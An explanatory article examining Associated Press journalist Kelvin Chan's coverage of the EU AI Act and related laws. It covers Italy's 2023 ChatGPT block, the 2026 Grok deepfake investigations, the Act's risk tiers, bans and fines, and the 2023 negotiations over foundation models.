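# Kelvin Chan's Associated Press reporting on the EU AI Act

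## Kelvin Chan, the Associated Press and European technology rules

Kelvin Chan is a business and technology writer in London for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that supplies stories to news outlets worldwide. Since 2021 he has reported on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they carry, bans a few uses and puts duties on the companies behind many others. It is well over a hundred pages long, and most people who know anything about it learned it from news stories like his.

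### From Hong Kong to London

Chan covered Asian business news before he covered European law. The Washington Examiner's *Kelvin Chan*, an archive of his stories from autumn 2014, shows him reporting from Hong Kong during the pro-democracy protests. In less than three weeks he covered the student boycott of classes, the police use of tear gas and the collapse of talks with the government. Between those stories he reported on Asian share prices, Chinese factory output and the stock market debut of the online retailer Alibaba.

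In September 2018 Insurance Journal ran a story by Chan about Google and the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people ask search engines to drop links about them. The oldest story in *Kelvin Chan*, Fortune's list of his AP stories, is from July 2019 and covers a British plan to make pornography sites check their visitors' ages. He was still writing about Hong Kong in October 2019, when he covered the barring of the activist Joshua Wong from an election there. That story appears in a similar list from PBS News, *Kelvin Chan, Associated Press*.

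Chan has always covered other subjects besides technology. He reported on the United Nations climate talks in Egypt in November 2022, according to PBS News, and in March 2023 Advisor.ca carried his reports on eurozone inflation and the rescue of the bank Credit Suisse. His most recent articles listed at Fortune cover Canada's last hockey stick factory (October 2025), a helium shortage, the etiquette of group chats and King Charles III's warning about the dangers of AI (17 September 2026). Quartz credits him as "AP Business Writer", which seems about right, as he is a generalist who explains everything from laws to phone settings for readers who don't follow those subjects.

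### How a wire story reaches readers

AP sends out a story as a single text, which each subscribing outlet may shorten and publish under its own headline. When a company responds or an official comments, AP sends an updated version to replace the first, but outlets that published early may never use it. Several versions can therefore circulate under Chan's name on the same day, and a headline is weak evidence of what he wrote.

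The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that gathers reports on how companies treat people, posted Chan's story on the December 2023 AI Act deal under its own heading. The Centre lists the story as Chan's *EU agrees on landmark artificial intelligence rules* (2023), and the rest of its heading is "key safeguards but serious loopholes remain". AP's headline, "Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules", appears below it.

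Chan reports "loopholes" as a worry of rights groups, but the Centre's heading states them as a fact, so anyone who read only the heading got a harsher verdict than AP's. The Centre also shortened the story, marking the cuts with dots. The cuts were not especially slanted, since the Centre kept both a law professor's praise for the rules and a campaigner's complaint about "huge flaws".

### How the EU makes a law

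Three institutions took part in that deal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, each decide what changes they want, and both must then pass the same text. To agree on one, they usually hold a trilogue, a round of closed negotiations between small teams from Parliament and the Council, with the Commission mediating.

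A trilogue ends in a political agreement, which becomes law only after officials finish the wording and both Parliament and the Council approve it. On the night of the agreement, a reporter has press conferences and statements but no final text. This is why Chan's December 2023 story mentions technical details still to come and a vote in Parliament early the next year.

Five dates give the Act's path:

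- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposed it.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators reached the deal.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approved the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council did the same.
- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.

The Act's duties then took effect in stages, and the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, only from August 2026. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, not quite halfway through this process. Regulators who wanted to act on chatbots in the meantime had to use existing laws.

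### The three laws already on his beat

Chan had been covering those laws for years. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Organisations need a legal basis for using the information and must tell people how they use it, and people can object. National privacy authorities enforce the GDPR, and the authority in the EU country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead. According to the summary at PBS News, Chan reported on 15 September 2023 that TikTok had been fined $368 million for failing to protect children's privacy, the app's first punishment under Europe's data privacy rules.

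The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal and harmful content online. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission itself supervises their compliance with these duties. Chan wrote an explainer on 22 August 2023, three days before the duties took effect.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that sets rules for a handful of "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly reach customers without them. The Commission also enforces this law. Chan's story of 25 March 2024, in the list at Fortune, covered the first DMA investigations, into Apple, Google and Meta.

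All three laws apply to AI when a company uses it to do something they already cover, such as collecting personal data or spreading content on a very large platform, though lawmakers wrote none of them with chatbots in mind. In March 2024, before the AI Act was in force, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Facebook, TikTok and others how they were reducing the risks of generative AI. The DMA has mattered less here. When the Commission opened a case in December 2025 over Google's use of web content for its AI, it used the EU's older antitrust rules. Chan reported on both the 2024 requests and the Google case.

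### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

The first big test came on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so no other country's authority had the lead and Italy could act alone. AP's main story was D'Emilio and O'Brien's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023), to which Chan contributed from London.

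The trigger was a data breach on 20 March, when a bug let some people see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI put the share of paying subscribers whose personal data might have leaked at 1.2%. The Garante's complaints went a good deal further than the bug:

- OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models.
- It did not notify the people whose data it had collected.
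- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about individuals.
- Nothing checked users' ages, so children could get unsuitable answers.

The first and third of these concern how anyone builds a large language model, and a company cannot fix them quickly. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done or risk a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its annual global revenue.

D'Emilio and O'Brien wrote that it was not clear how Italy would carry out a nationwide block, and that OpenAI had not replied to them. In a later version of the story, published in the Macau Daily Times as *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, OpenAI said late that night that it had switched ChatGPT off for Italian users at the government's request, while maintaining that it complied with European privacy law. The reported block thus consisted of an Italian order about data and OpenAI's decision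 to withdraw the service.

The AP story also quotes the European consumer group BEUC, which wanted authorities across the EU to investigate. BEUC expected the AI Act to take years, and its deputy director, Ursula Pachl, said that waiting for it "is not good enough".

On 12 April the Garante set out its requirements and promised to lift the ban if OpenAI met them by 30 April (ANSA, *OpenAI must take action on ChatGPT by 30/4*, 2023). The service came back two days early. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that OpenAI had added information on how it collects and uses training data, a form for people in the EU to object to that use, and an age check at sign-up.

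Reports differed on how fully OpenAI had met the demands. Fortune's headline says the company met them, and Chan's opening sentence is nearly as firm, though it attributes the news to OpenAI. Further down, the company's own wording was that it had "addressed or clarified the issues". The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) described only "the majority" of the measures as done. Chan's details also suggest that OpenAI had not fully complied. Screenshots shared by Italian users showed that the age check was a button asking people to confirm their age, and the new help pages were in English. When Chan asked whether Italian versions existed, a spokeswoman did not immediately respond.

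Italians could use ChatGPT again after its return, but it was still unresolved whether OpenAI had broken the law. On 30 January 2024, Chan reported that the Italian regulators had accused ChatGPT of violating EU privacy rules.

### Grok, 2026

The second case involves two of the laws. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs inside X, Musk's social media platform. In 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Late that December, Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted, including requests to digitally undress women and children.

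Chan (2026) described each country's reaction in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, published on 6 January. He wrote that the problem was worse with Grok than with other chatbots because Musk sells it as an edgier product with fewer safeguards, and because its replies on X are public, which lets the pictures spread. He cited the non-profit AI Forensics, which had examined 20,000 Grok images from a single week and found that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Commission spokesman called the output illegal and "disgusting", while xAI sent Chan an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

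According to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*, the EU ordered X to preserve its data, and on 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Similar functions reportedly stayed open on Grok's separate website. On 14 January X said it would stop users from depicting people in bikinis or underwear, but only where that is illegal.

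The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January. The investigation is narrower than the scandal and covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the main provisions at stake as Articles 34 and 35, which contain the duties to assess and mitigate risks. The Commission also widened an older inquiry into how X recommends posts, because X had said it would hand that task to Grok's AI. The Morning Sun's *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*, which has a Brussels dateline, doesn't mention the wider inquiry in its opening. The London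 copy that PBS carried mentions it second, so the story probably grew during the day.

*EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* (Chan, 2026), filed from London, explains that the investigation covers Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app, because the DSA "applies only to the biggest online platforms". That is a little too simple, because smaller services also have duties under the DSA. Only the biggest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, which is the duty in dispute. Chan adds that the case has no deadline and could end in promises from X or in a "hefty fine", which the DSA caps at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

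Three weeks later, on 17 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a GDPR inquiry into X over the same pictures. The regulator reasons that an altered photograph of a real person contains that person's data, and it is examining whether X handled the data of Europeans, including children, lawfully. Chan (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*, explained that Ireland was responsible for the inquiry because X has its European headquarters there. By the time the inquiry was announced, French prosecutors had raided X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation.

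The Commission's case has moved slowly. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to fix breaches of the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok investigation stayed open. An earlier DSA penalty of 120 million euros, imposed in December 2025 for faults including misleading blue checkmarks, is now before the courts. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is supporting Musk.

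In December 2026, while the Grok case was still undecided, Vergnolle (2026) reviewed X's three annual risk reports under the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new AI rules when it has yet to enforce the ones it has. The reports support her criticism of X's conduct, but her doubt about new rules is less convincing because even a vigorous DSA case would not cover Grok's website and app, as Chan had pointed out in January. An AI Act ban on systems that make such images, which the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* the same week as Vergnolle's article, is not limited to large platforms.

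## Risk levels, banned uses and fines

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, most recently "nudification" apps. For everything else, its requirements depend on what a system is used for and how much harm it could do in that use. Chan summarized this scheme in a few paragraphs each time the law moved forward, and both the law and his summary changed between 2021 and 2024.

### The four levels

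The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the final text of the law, has no article that lists four levels of risk. The count of four comes from the Commission's way of presenting it, and each level corresponds to a different part of the text:

- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans the use. An example is social scoring, in which a system rates people on their behaviour over time and the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of their lives.
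- High risk: Article 6 picks out systems that companies may sell only if they meet strict requirements. Software that filters job applications is one.
- Limited risk: Article 50 requires disclosure. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no duties for systems such as spam filters, though Article 95 encourages their makers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

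A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as some medical software does. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and design it so that a person can override or stop it.

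A provider can exempt an AI system listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

The risk level depends on how a technology is used, so the same image-recognition software could be harmless in a photo album and illegal in a police camera. The levels can also overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, count only three tiers and compare them to a traffic light: red for the bans, yellow for high risk and green for everything else. This scheme is easier to remember, but it hides the disclosure duties,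 the part of the Act most people will come across.

### How the explanation changed

Chan's Associated Press story of 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the act, gives the fullest account of the levels. He described a "four-level" approach and gave examples for each level: government social scoring; systems that screen school, job or loan applicants; chatbots; and email spam filters. His explanation follows the proposal closely.

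AP's story circulated in at least three lengths, so not every reader got the same details. The shortest, an Associated Press text that the Indian site LatestLY carried, omits the number of risk levels, the fines and any critics. Associated Press' *EU Proposes Rules for High-Risk AI* (2021) adds the fines and one sentence of criticism. Only the longest version quotes a critic by name. The shortest version is better on labeling, since it mentions that deepfakes would need labels as well as chatbots, a detail the longer versions leave out.

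WHYY's *How Europe is leading the world in the push to regulate AI* (2023) is a copy of AP's story on the European Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023. It has no byline. Chan probably wrote it, since its line about labelling chatbots nearly repeats his 2021 wording and his March 2024 story uses the same question-and-answer form. But agency reporters reuse each other's background paragraphs, so crediting AP is safer. The story mentions four risk levels, "from minimal to unacceptable", but doesn't name the middle two. Its examples range from video games and spam filters, through hiring software, to social scoring.

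In March 2024, Chan no longer gave the number of risk levels. In *Europe's world-first AI rules get final approval from lawmakers*, Chan (2024) wrote that the riskier an application is, the more scrutiny it faces, and described low-risk, high-risk and banned uses. He also defined social scoring as systems that "govern how people behave", which is looser than his 2021 wording because the systems judge people by their behaviour, and any control over it is a side effect.

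On the day of the vote, AP changed that story's sentence about low-risk systems such as spam filters and content recommendations. In the earlier version, which Macau Daily Times published as *Europe's world-first AI rules are set for final approval* (2024), these systems face "light rules such as revealing that they are powered by AI". In the version after the vote, companies "can choose to follow voluntary requirements and codes of conduct".

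The later sentence fits the law. Nobody has to announce that a spam filter uses AI, and the European Commission describes the majority of systems as free of "additional legal obligations". The earlier sentence wrongly applied the disclosure duty for chatbots and deepfakes to everything below high risk. After the correction, the story still says that deepfakes need labels, but it no longer mentions any duty to disclose a chatbot.

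Content recommendation is also a less settled example of low risk than spam filtering. In June 2023, Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of major social media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final law left them off.

### A law modelled on product safety

Chan has compared the Act with the EU's safety rules for cosmetics, cars and toys, and in March 2024 he wrote that it began as "consumer safety legislation". The comparison fits the high-risk rules, which Kaminski and Selbst trace to the framework the EU uses for toys and lifts. Under that framework, a manufacturer checks its product against essential requirements, sometimes with an outside body, and puts the CE mark on it. It may then sell the product anywhere in the EU, while national authorities watch the market for dangerous goods. The comparison also conveys that the Act is partly a trade law, because one set of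 rules replaces up to 27 and lets a compliant product be sold in every member state.

This approach works less well for the harms that made the Act famous. An engineer can measure how often a toy's small parts come loose and set a limit. It is much harder to say how much discrimination by a hiring system is acceptable, and Kaminski and Selbst argue that a framework for reducing risk treats some remaining harm to people's rights as tolerable. They also point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress and leaves that to other laws. The customer of a hiring system is the employer, so an applicant it wrongly rejects is not in the position of a customer with a faulty product.

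Two other parts of the Act don't fit the comparison with product rules. The Act bans some uses no matter how well the product works. The general-purpose models behind chatbots also needed their own chapter, because product rules are written for products with a specific purpose.

### What Parliament voted for in June 2023

AP opened its June 2023 story by reporting that lawmakers had "signed off" on the world's first comprehensive AI rules. But according to the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), members only adopted amendments to the Commission's proposal, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and then sent the matter back to the committee in charge of negotiations.

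The amendments were a negotiating position, because the member governments had not accepted them. Parliament voted on them to tell its negotiators what to ask for, but left its first reading open. It made its real decision in March 2024, on a text that the trilogue had changed considerably.

AP called Parliament's vote "one of the last steps" in its second paragraph and explained at the end of the story that three-way talks would follow and might bring changes. But in the middle, AP described Parliament's demands in the present tense, as if they were already rules. It said, for example, that predictive policing "is also out" and that fines could reach 40 million euros. Neither provision survived in that form, and Parliament's additions on ChatGPT, which the story also covered, went into the same negotiations.

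### Police face scanning

The ban on live face scanning changed more than any other demand between the vote and the law. The Act calls this technology real-time remote biometric identification. Cameras film a crowd, and software compares each face, or another physical trait, with a database while the people are still there.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal banned police from scanning faces in public places, with exceptions. Chan called this a prohibition "in principle" and listed the exceptions as searching for a missing child or a wanted person and preventing a terror attack. His careful wording matches the Council of the European Union's slides on the proposal, where three other bans are labelled "absolute" and police face scanning is set apart.

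Chan reported that some EU lawmakers and digital rights groups wanted the exceptions removed because they feared authorities would later use them to justify much wider scanning. They also called the technology intrusive and inaccurate. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, told Chan that it threatened "our open societies" and would incriminate innocent people. The Commission acknowledges the accuracy problem in its own guidance, where it notes that even a 0.1% error rate matters in a place like a train station. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day, that rate would produce 100 mistakes.

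Chan's story omits another objection, which appears in a Reuters report published the same day in Insurance Journal, *EU Announces Tough Draft Rules on Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, complained that the draft left room for surveillance by companies as well as governments. The proposed ban covered only law enforcement.

In June 2023, Parliament sided with the campaigners and voted to ban real-time identification in public places by anyone, not only police, with no exceptions. AP reported that Parliament rejected an amendment that would have let police use it to search for missing children or prevent terrorist attacks. Parliament also wanted to allow identification from recorded footage only for prosecuting serious crimes, and only with a judge's approval.

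In the December 2023 trilogue, the governments won exemptions for their police. They argued that officers need the technology for the most serious crimes, and Chan's March 2024 story gives kidnapping and terrorism as examples. He reported the governments' case in less depth than their critics'. In his April 2021 and March 2024 stories, it comes across as a list of emergencies, with no minister or police officer arguing for it. He named the critics in 2021 and gave their reasons.

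The final wording allows police to scan faces live where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people and the victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- locating a suspect in one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

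In all three cases, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are already looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything. No authority may rely on the system's output alone to make a decision that harms someone.

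The exceptions also apply only in countries that pass a national law to use them. A country may choose stricter rules or allow none of the exceptions, so the ban can be complete in one member state and partial in another.

Chan wrote in March 2024 that the Act bans police from scanning faces in public "except for serious crimes". This is broadly right, but it omits that each country decides whether to allow the exceptions and, more importantly, that the ban covers only "real-time" scanning. Police may still use face recognition on recorded footage to identify a suspect, with prior authorisation. On the whole, the final text is much closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the version Parliament voted for, and campaigners lost most of this argument.

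### The rest of the list

Digital rights groups had more success with other parts of the Act. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says the final Act contains more bans than the Commission proposed, and credits groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now with an important role in defending fundamental rights during the process. The Commission had proposed bans covering harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and police face scanning. The final law extends the ban on social scoring to private companies. It also forbids building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

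The final law narrowed other bans that Parliament had added. Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The law bans predictive policing only where a system relies solely on profiling or personality traits to forecast that a person will commit a crime. The AP story of June 2023 described predictive policing tools as banned without qualification, but Chan reflected the change in March 2024 by writing of "some types of predictive policing".

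The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such material, or a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second rule is the one that would matter for a product like Grok, which xAI did not market as a nudification app. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

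### The fines

Chan's April 2021 story put the maximum fine at "30,000 euros (more than $36,000)" or, for companies, 6% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The euro figure is a thousand times too low. The Library of Congress' summary of the proposal, *European Union* (2021), and the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide to the draft, *Fines under the AI Act*, both give 30 million euros. Reuters reported the correct figure the same day. Two outlets printed AP's wrong figure with a matching dollar conversion, so the error almost certainly came from AP rather than a subscriber. There is no sign that AP corrected it.

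The error matters only for companies with less than 500 million euros in revenue. The proposal capped fines at 30 million euros or 6% of revenue, whichever was higher, and the two amounts are equal at 500 million. A company with 100 million euros in revenue could therefore be fined up to 30 million, but AP's figure would put the maximum at 6 million. For larger companies such as Google and Facebook, AP's figure gives the correct maximum.

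During the negotiations, Parliament's version raised the top maximum fine to 40 million euros or 7%, the figures AP reported in June 2023, but the final law set it at 35 million or 7%. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces the current text of Article 99, sets out the general penalties. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the separate maximum fine for companies that provide general-purpose models.

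| Breach | Proposal of 2021 | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 30 million euros or 6% | 35 million euros or 7% |
| Most other breaches | 20 million euros or 4% | 15 million euros or 3% |
| False or incomplete information to authorities | 10 million euros or 2% | 7.5 million euros or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | no separate ceiling | 15 million euros or 3% |

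The final law raised the proposed penalty only for banned uses. It set lower penalties than the proposal for the breaches a normal company is most likely to commit, such as poor documentation of a high-risk system.

The AI Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of global revenue, apply only to banned uses, but Chan wrote in March 2024 that they could apply to "violations of the AI Act". The AP's June 2023 story had at least tied its figure to "extreme cases". The simplification is most misleading for the companies his readers know best, because the March story also discusses the duties of OpenAI and Google as makers of general-purpose models, for which the limit is 3%. For a company with 100 billion euros in revenue, that lowers the maximum fine from 7 billion euros to 3 billion.

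Chan also left out that the higher of the two numbers applies to most companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized businesses. A start-up with 10 million euros in revenue therefore risks a fine of at most 700,000 euros for a banned use, not 35 million. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, which EU law calls small mid-caps, except for banned uses. A small mid-cap with 100 million euros in revenue now faces up to 35 million euros for a banned use but only 3 million for most other breaches.

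Like journalists, the Commission has had trouble summarising these tiers. Its question-and-answer page on the Act puts breaches of data requirements in the top tier, as the 2021 proposal did, but Article 99 does not put them there. The page also gives the figure for false information as 1.5%, but in the law it is 1%.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the first bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced a fine or any other enforcement action under them.

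## Foundation models: the 2023 dispute, the deal and the warnings of catastrophe

The AI Act bases its risk levels on a system's purpose, but some AI models have no specific purpose. Other companies could build a homework helper or a hiring tool on GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2023. A dispute over how to regulate such models put the whole Act at risk that November, and Chan covered it in the week it ended.

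### Rules for uses, models without one

In *Europe's world-leading artificial intelligence rules are facing a do-or-die moment* (4 December 2023), Chan quoted Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, on why foundation models were hard to regulate. McGowan said that regulating them "goes against the logic of the entire law", because the law ranks specific uses by risk and with a general-purpose system "you don't know how they're applied". She still wanted rules for them, saying that without any there would be no accountability "down the food chain", where other companies build services on the models.

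Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on GPT-4. The tool is high-risk, so the firm must show that the data behind it is suitable, but OpenAI chose most of that data and the firm can't inspect it. If the law covers only the tool, the firm has a duty it can't fulfil. Extending the law to the model would require OpenAI to guard against harm from products it has never heard of. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to putting this duty on model makers, arguing that they can't foresee or fully prevent what other people's applications do.

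Chan wrote that the 2021 draft "barely mentioned" general-purpose systems and that the boom in generative AI changed this. But member governments had begun to address general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI while it chaired the Council in 2021, mainly to say that the Act did not cover it as such. France, which chaired next, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems.

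### Foundation models and language models

In the same story, Chan wrote that foundation models are "also known as large language models", and AP repeated the phrase on 6 and 8 December. The two terms overlap, but they don't mean the same thing. A large language model is trained on a very large amount of text and produces text. A foundation model is any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and it may work with pictures, sound or video.

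Parliament's definition, which appears in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), requires training "on broad data at scale" and generality of output, but does not mention language. The article names both ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E as programs that run on such models. Chan's shorthand fits GPT-4, the model most at issue, but a reader could conclude that the new rules would not cover image generators. The shorthand also does not fit well with his next words, which describe these systems as learning from "written works and images".

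Chan contrasted foundation models with "traditional AI", which he said follows "predetermined rules". Some older software does, but spam filters and face recognition systems learn from examples, as foundation models do.

### From Parliament's vote to the November paper

Parliament's June 2023 position set requirements for every foundation model, whatever its risk category. AP's story on the vote, as published by WHYY, highlighted a requirement to document thoroughly any copyrighted material used in training. Writers and musicians could then find out whether a company had used their work, and seek redress. Lincoln Daily News listed other requirements for systems like ChatGPT, including disclosure of AI-generated content and safeguards against illegal content.

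By late October the negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Parliament had given up its uniform rules for this. On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy turned against regulating foundation models at all. Kohn and van Neerven write that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

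The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which the press obtained ten days later. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. A governance body could check them, but there would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) adds that sanctions could follow only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment. A parliament official told Euractiv anonymously, "This is a declaration of war."

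Chan described the paper in one sentence, as "a position paper advocating for self-regulation". That is accurate, but it omits the model cards and the possibility of later penalties, which made the proposal somewhat more than a promise of good conduct. He also left out the governments' reasoning. Reuters quotes the paper's statement that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", which is nearly the same as McGowan's point about the logic of the law. Chan therefore reported the three governments' motive but not their argument, and the best argument for their position in his reporting came from McGowan, a campaigner who wanted the models regulated.

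### The motive and the lobbying

Chan wrote that the change of heart "was seen as" a move to help two home-grown companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. He didn't say who saw it that way, but he quoted Nick Reiners, an analyst at the political risk firm Eurasia Group, on Europe's determination not to let American companies dominate AI as they had dominated cloud computing and social media.

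Decent evidence supports this reading. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that regulating applications was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Cédric O, a Mistral cofounder who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital economy minister until the previous year, was leading the company's lobbying.

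Chan mentioned that Mistral executives had "squabbled online" with a researcher from a non-profit backed by Elon Musk, but named nobody. Meyer describes what is almost certainly the same quarrel, between O and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Tegmark objected to former ministers doing political work on their old portfolios. Without the names, the episode looks like a spat between enthusiasts and worriers, and the reader loses good evidence for the motive given two paragraphs earlier.

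On the other side, Chan cited an open letter in which "influential computer scientists" warned of "a historic failure". Verfassungsblog says the letter was addressed to the German government and dated 28 November. Euronews (2023) reported that Atomium, a European organisation for science media and democracy, had sent a different letter to the leaders of all three countries two days earlier.

In Chan's story, Aleph Alpha said it supported the risk-based approach but called it "not applicable" to foundation models, which it said needed "more flexible and dynamic" rules. Google's position is less clear from the story. Its top legal officer, Kent Walker, calls AI "too important not to regulate" and asks for good rules, but takes no position on foundation models. Foo, who covered the same speech for Reuters, also quoted Walker's preference for "holding actors responsible when they violate public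 trust" over "micromanaging progress", which gives some idea of the kind of law Google wanted.

### Three stories in five days

AP published its second story on 6 December, as the final talks began. A copy, The Christian Science Monitor's *EU leaders in a race against time*, credits AP without naming Chan, so it may not be his. His byline is on the third, Chan, in *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*, from the night of 8 December. The people and groups quoted were:

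| Story | Campaigners | Companies and lobby groups | Officials and lawmakers | Outside analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | McGowan; the scientists' letter | Google; Aleph Alpha | Thierry Breton, European commissioner; Dragos Tudorache, Parliament | Reiners |
| 6 December | Kris Shrishak, Irish Council for Civil Liberties; Avaaz | none | Carme Artigas, Spanish minister; Brando Benifei, Parliament | none |
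| 8 December | Daniel Leufer, Access Now | Daniel Friedlaender, tech lobby group CCIA | Breton; Benifei | Anu Bradford, Columbia Law School |

The three stories include the views of both industry and its critics, but none has any comment from a French, German or Italian minister. That is an obvious gap, because those governments caused the crisis. Artigas, speaking for Spain, which was chairing the Council, said only that negotiators had agreed on 85% of the technical wording.

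Reiners saw a "small chance but growing chance" that the Act would not be agreed before the European elections of June 2024. Shrishak thought the odds of a deal that week were "pretty high" because every negotiator wanted a political win, though he wouldn't rule out failure. The negotiators did reach a deal, as Shrishak had thought likely, but Reiners had never called failure likely, and AP's "do-or-die" headline was stronger than anything Reiners said. Officials had hoped to finish the talks in one night, but they took a 22-hour session and another full day. Breton tweeted "Deal!" just before midnight on the Friday.

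On 4 December Chan called foundation models "the thorniest issue". In the 6 December story, Benifei reported "some movement" on foundation models and "more issues" on facial recognition. On 8 December Chan wrote that face scanning "became the thorniest topic", and that negotiators had reached a tentative compromise on foundation models early in the talks.

Chan didn't explain why the models turned out to be easier, but a compromise text that the Commission had circulated on 19 November probably helped. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept two tiers of duties and added non-binding codes of practice. The final law has the same outline, so most of the compromise was already written when the negotiators met.

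### The duties in the deal

Chan set out the agreed duties in two sentences, one for each tier. Every company building a foundation model would have to:

- draw up technical documentation;
- comply with EU copyright law;
- give details of the content used for training.

Companies whose models pose "systemic risks" would also have to:

- assess and reduce those risks;
- report serious incidents;
- put cybersecurity measures in place;
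- report the models' energy efficiency.

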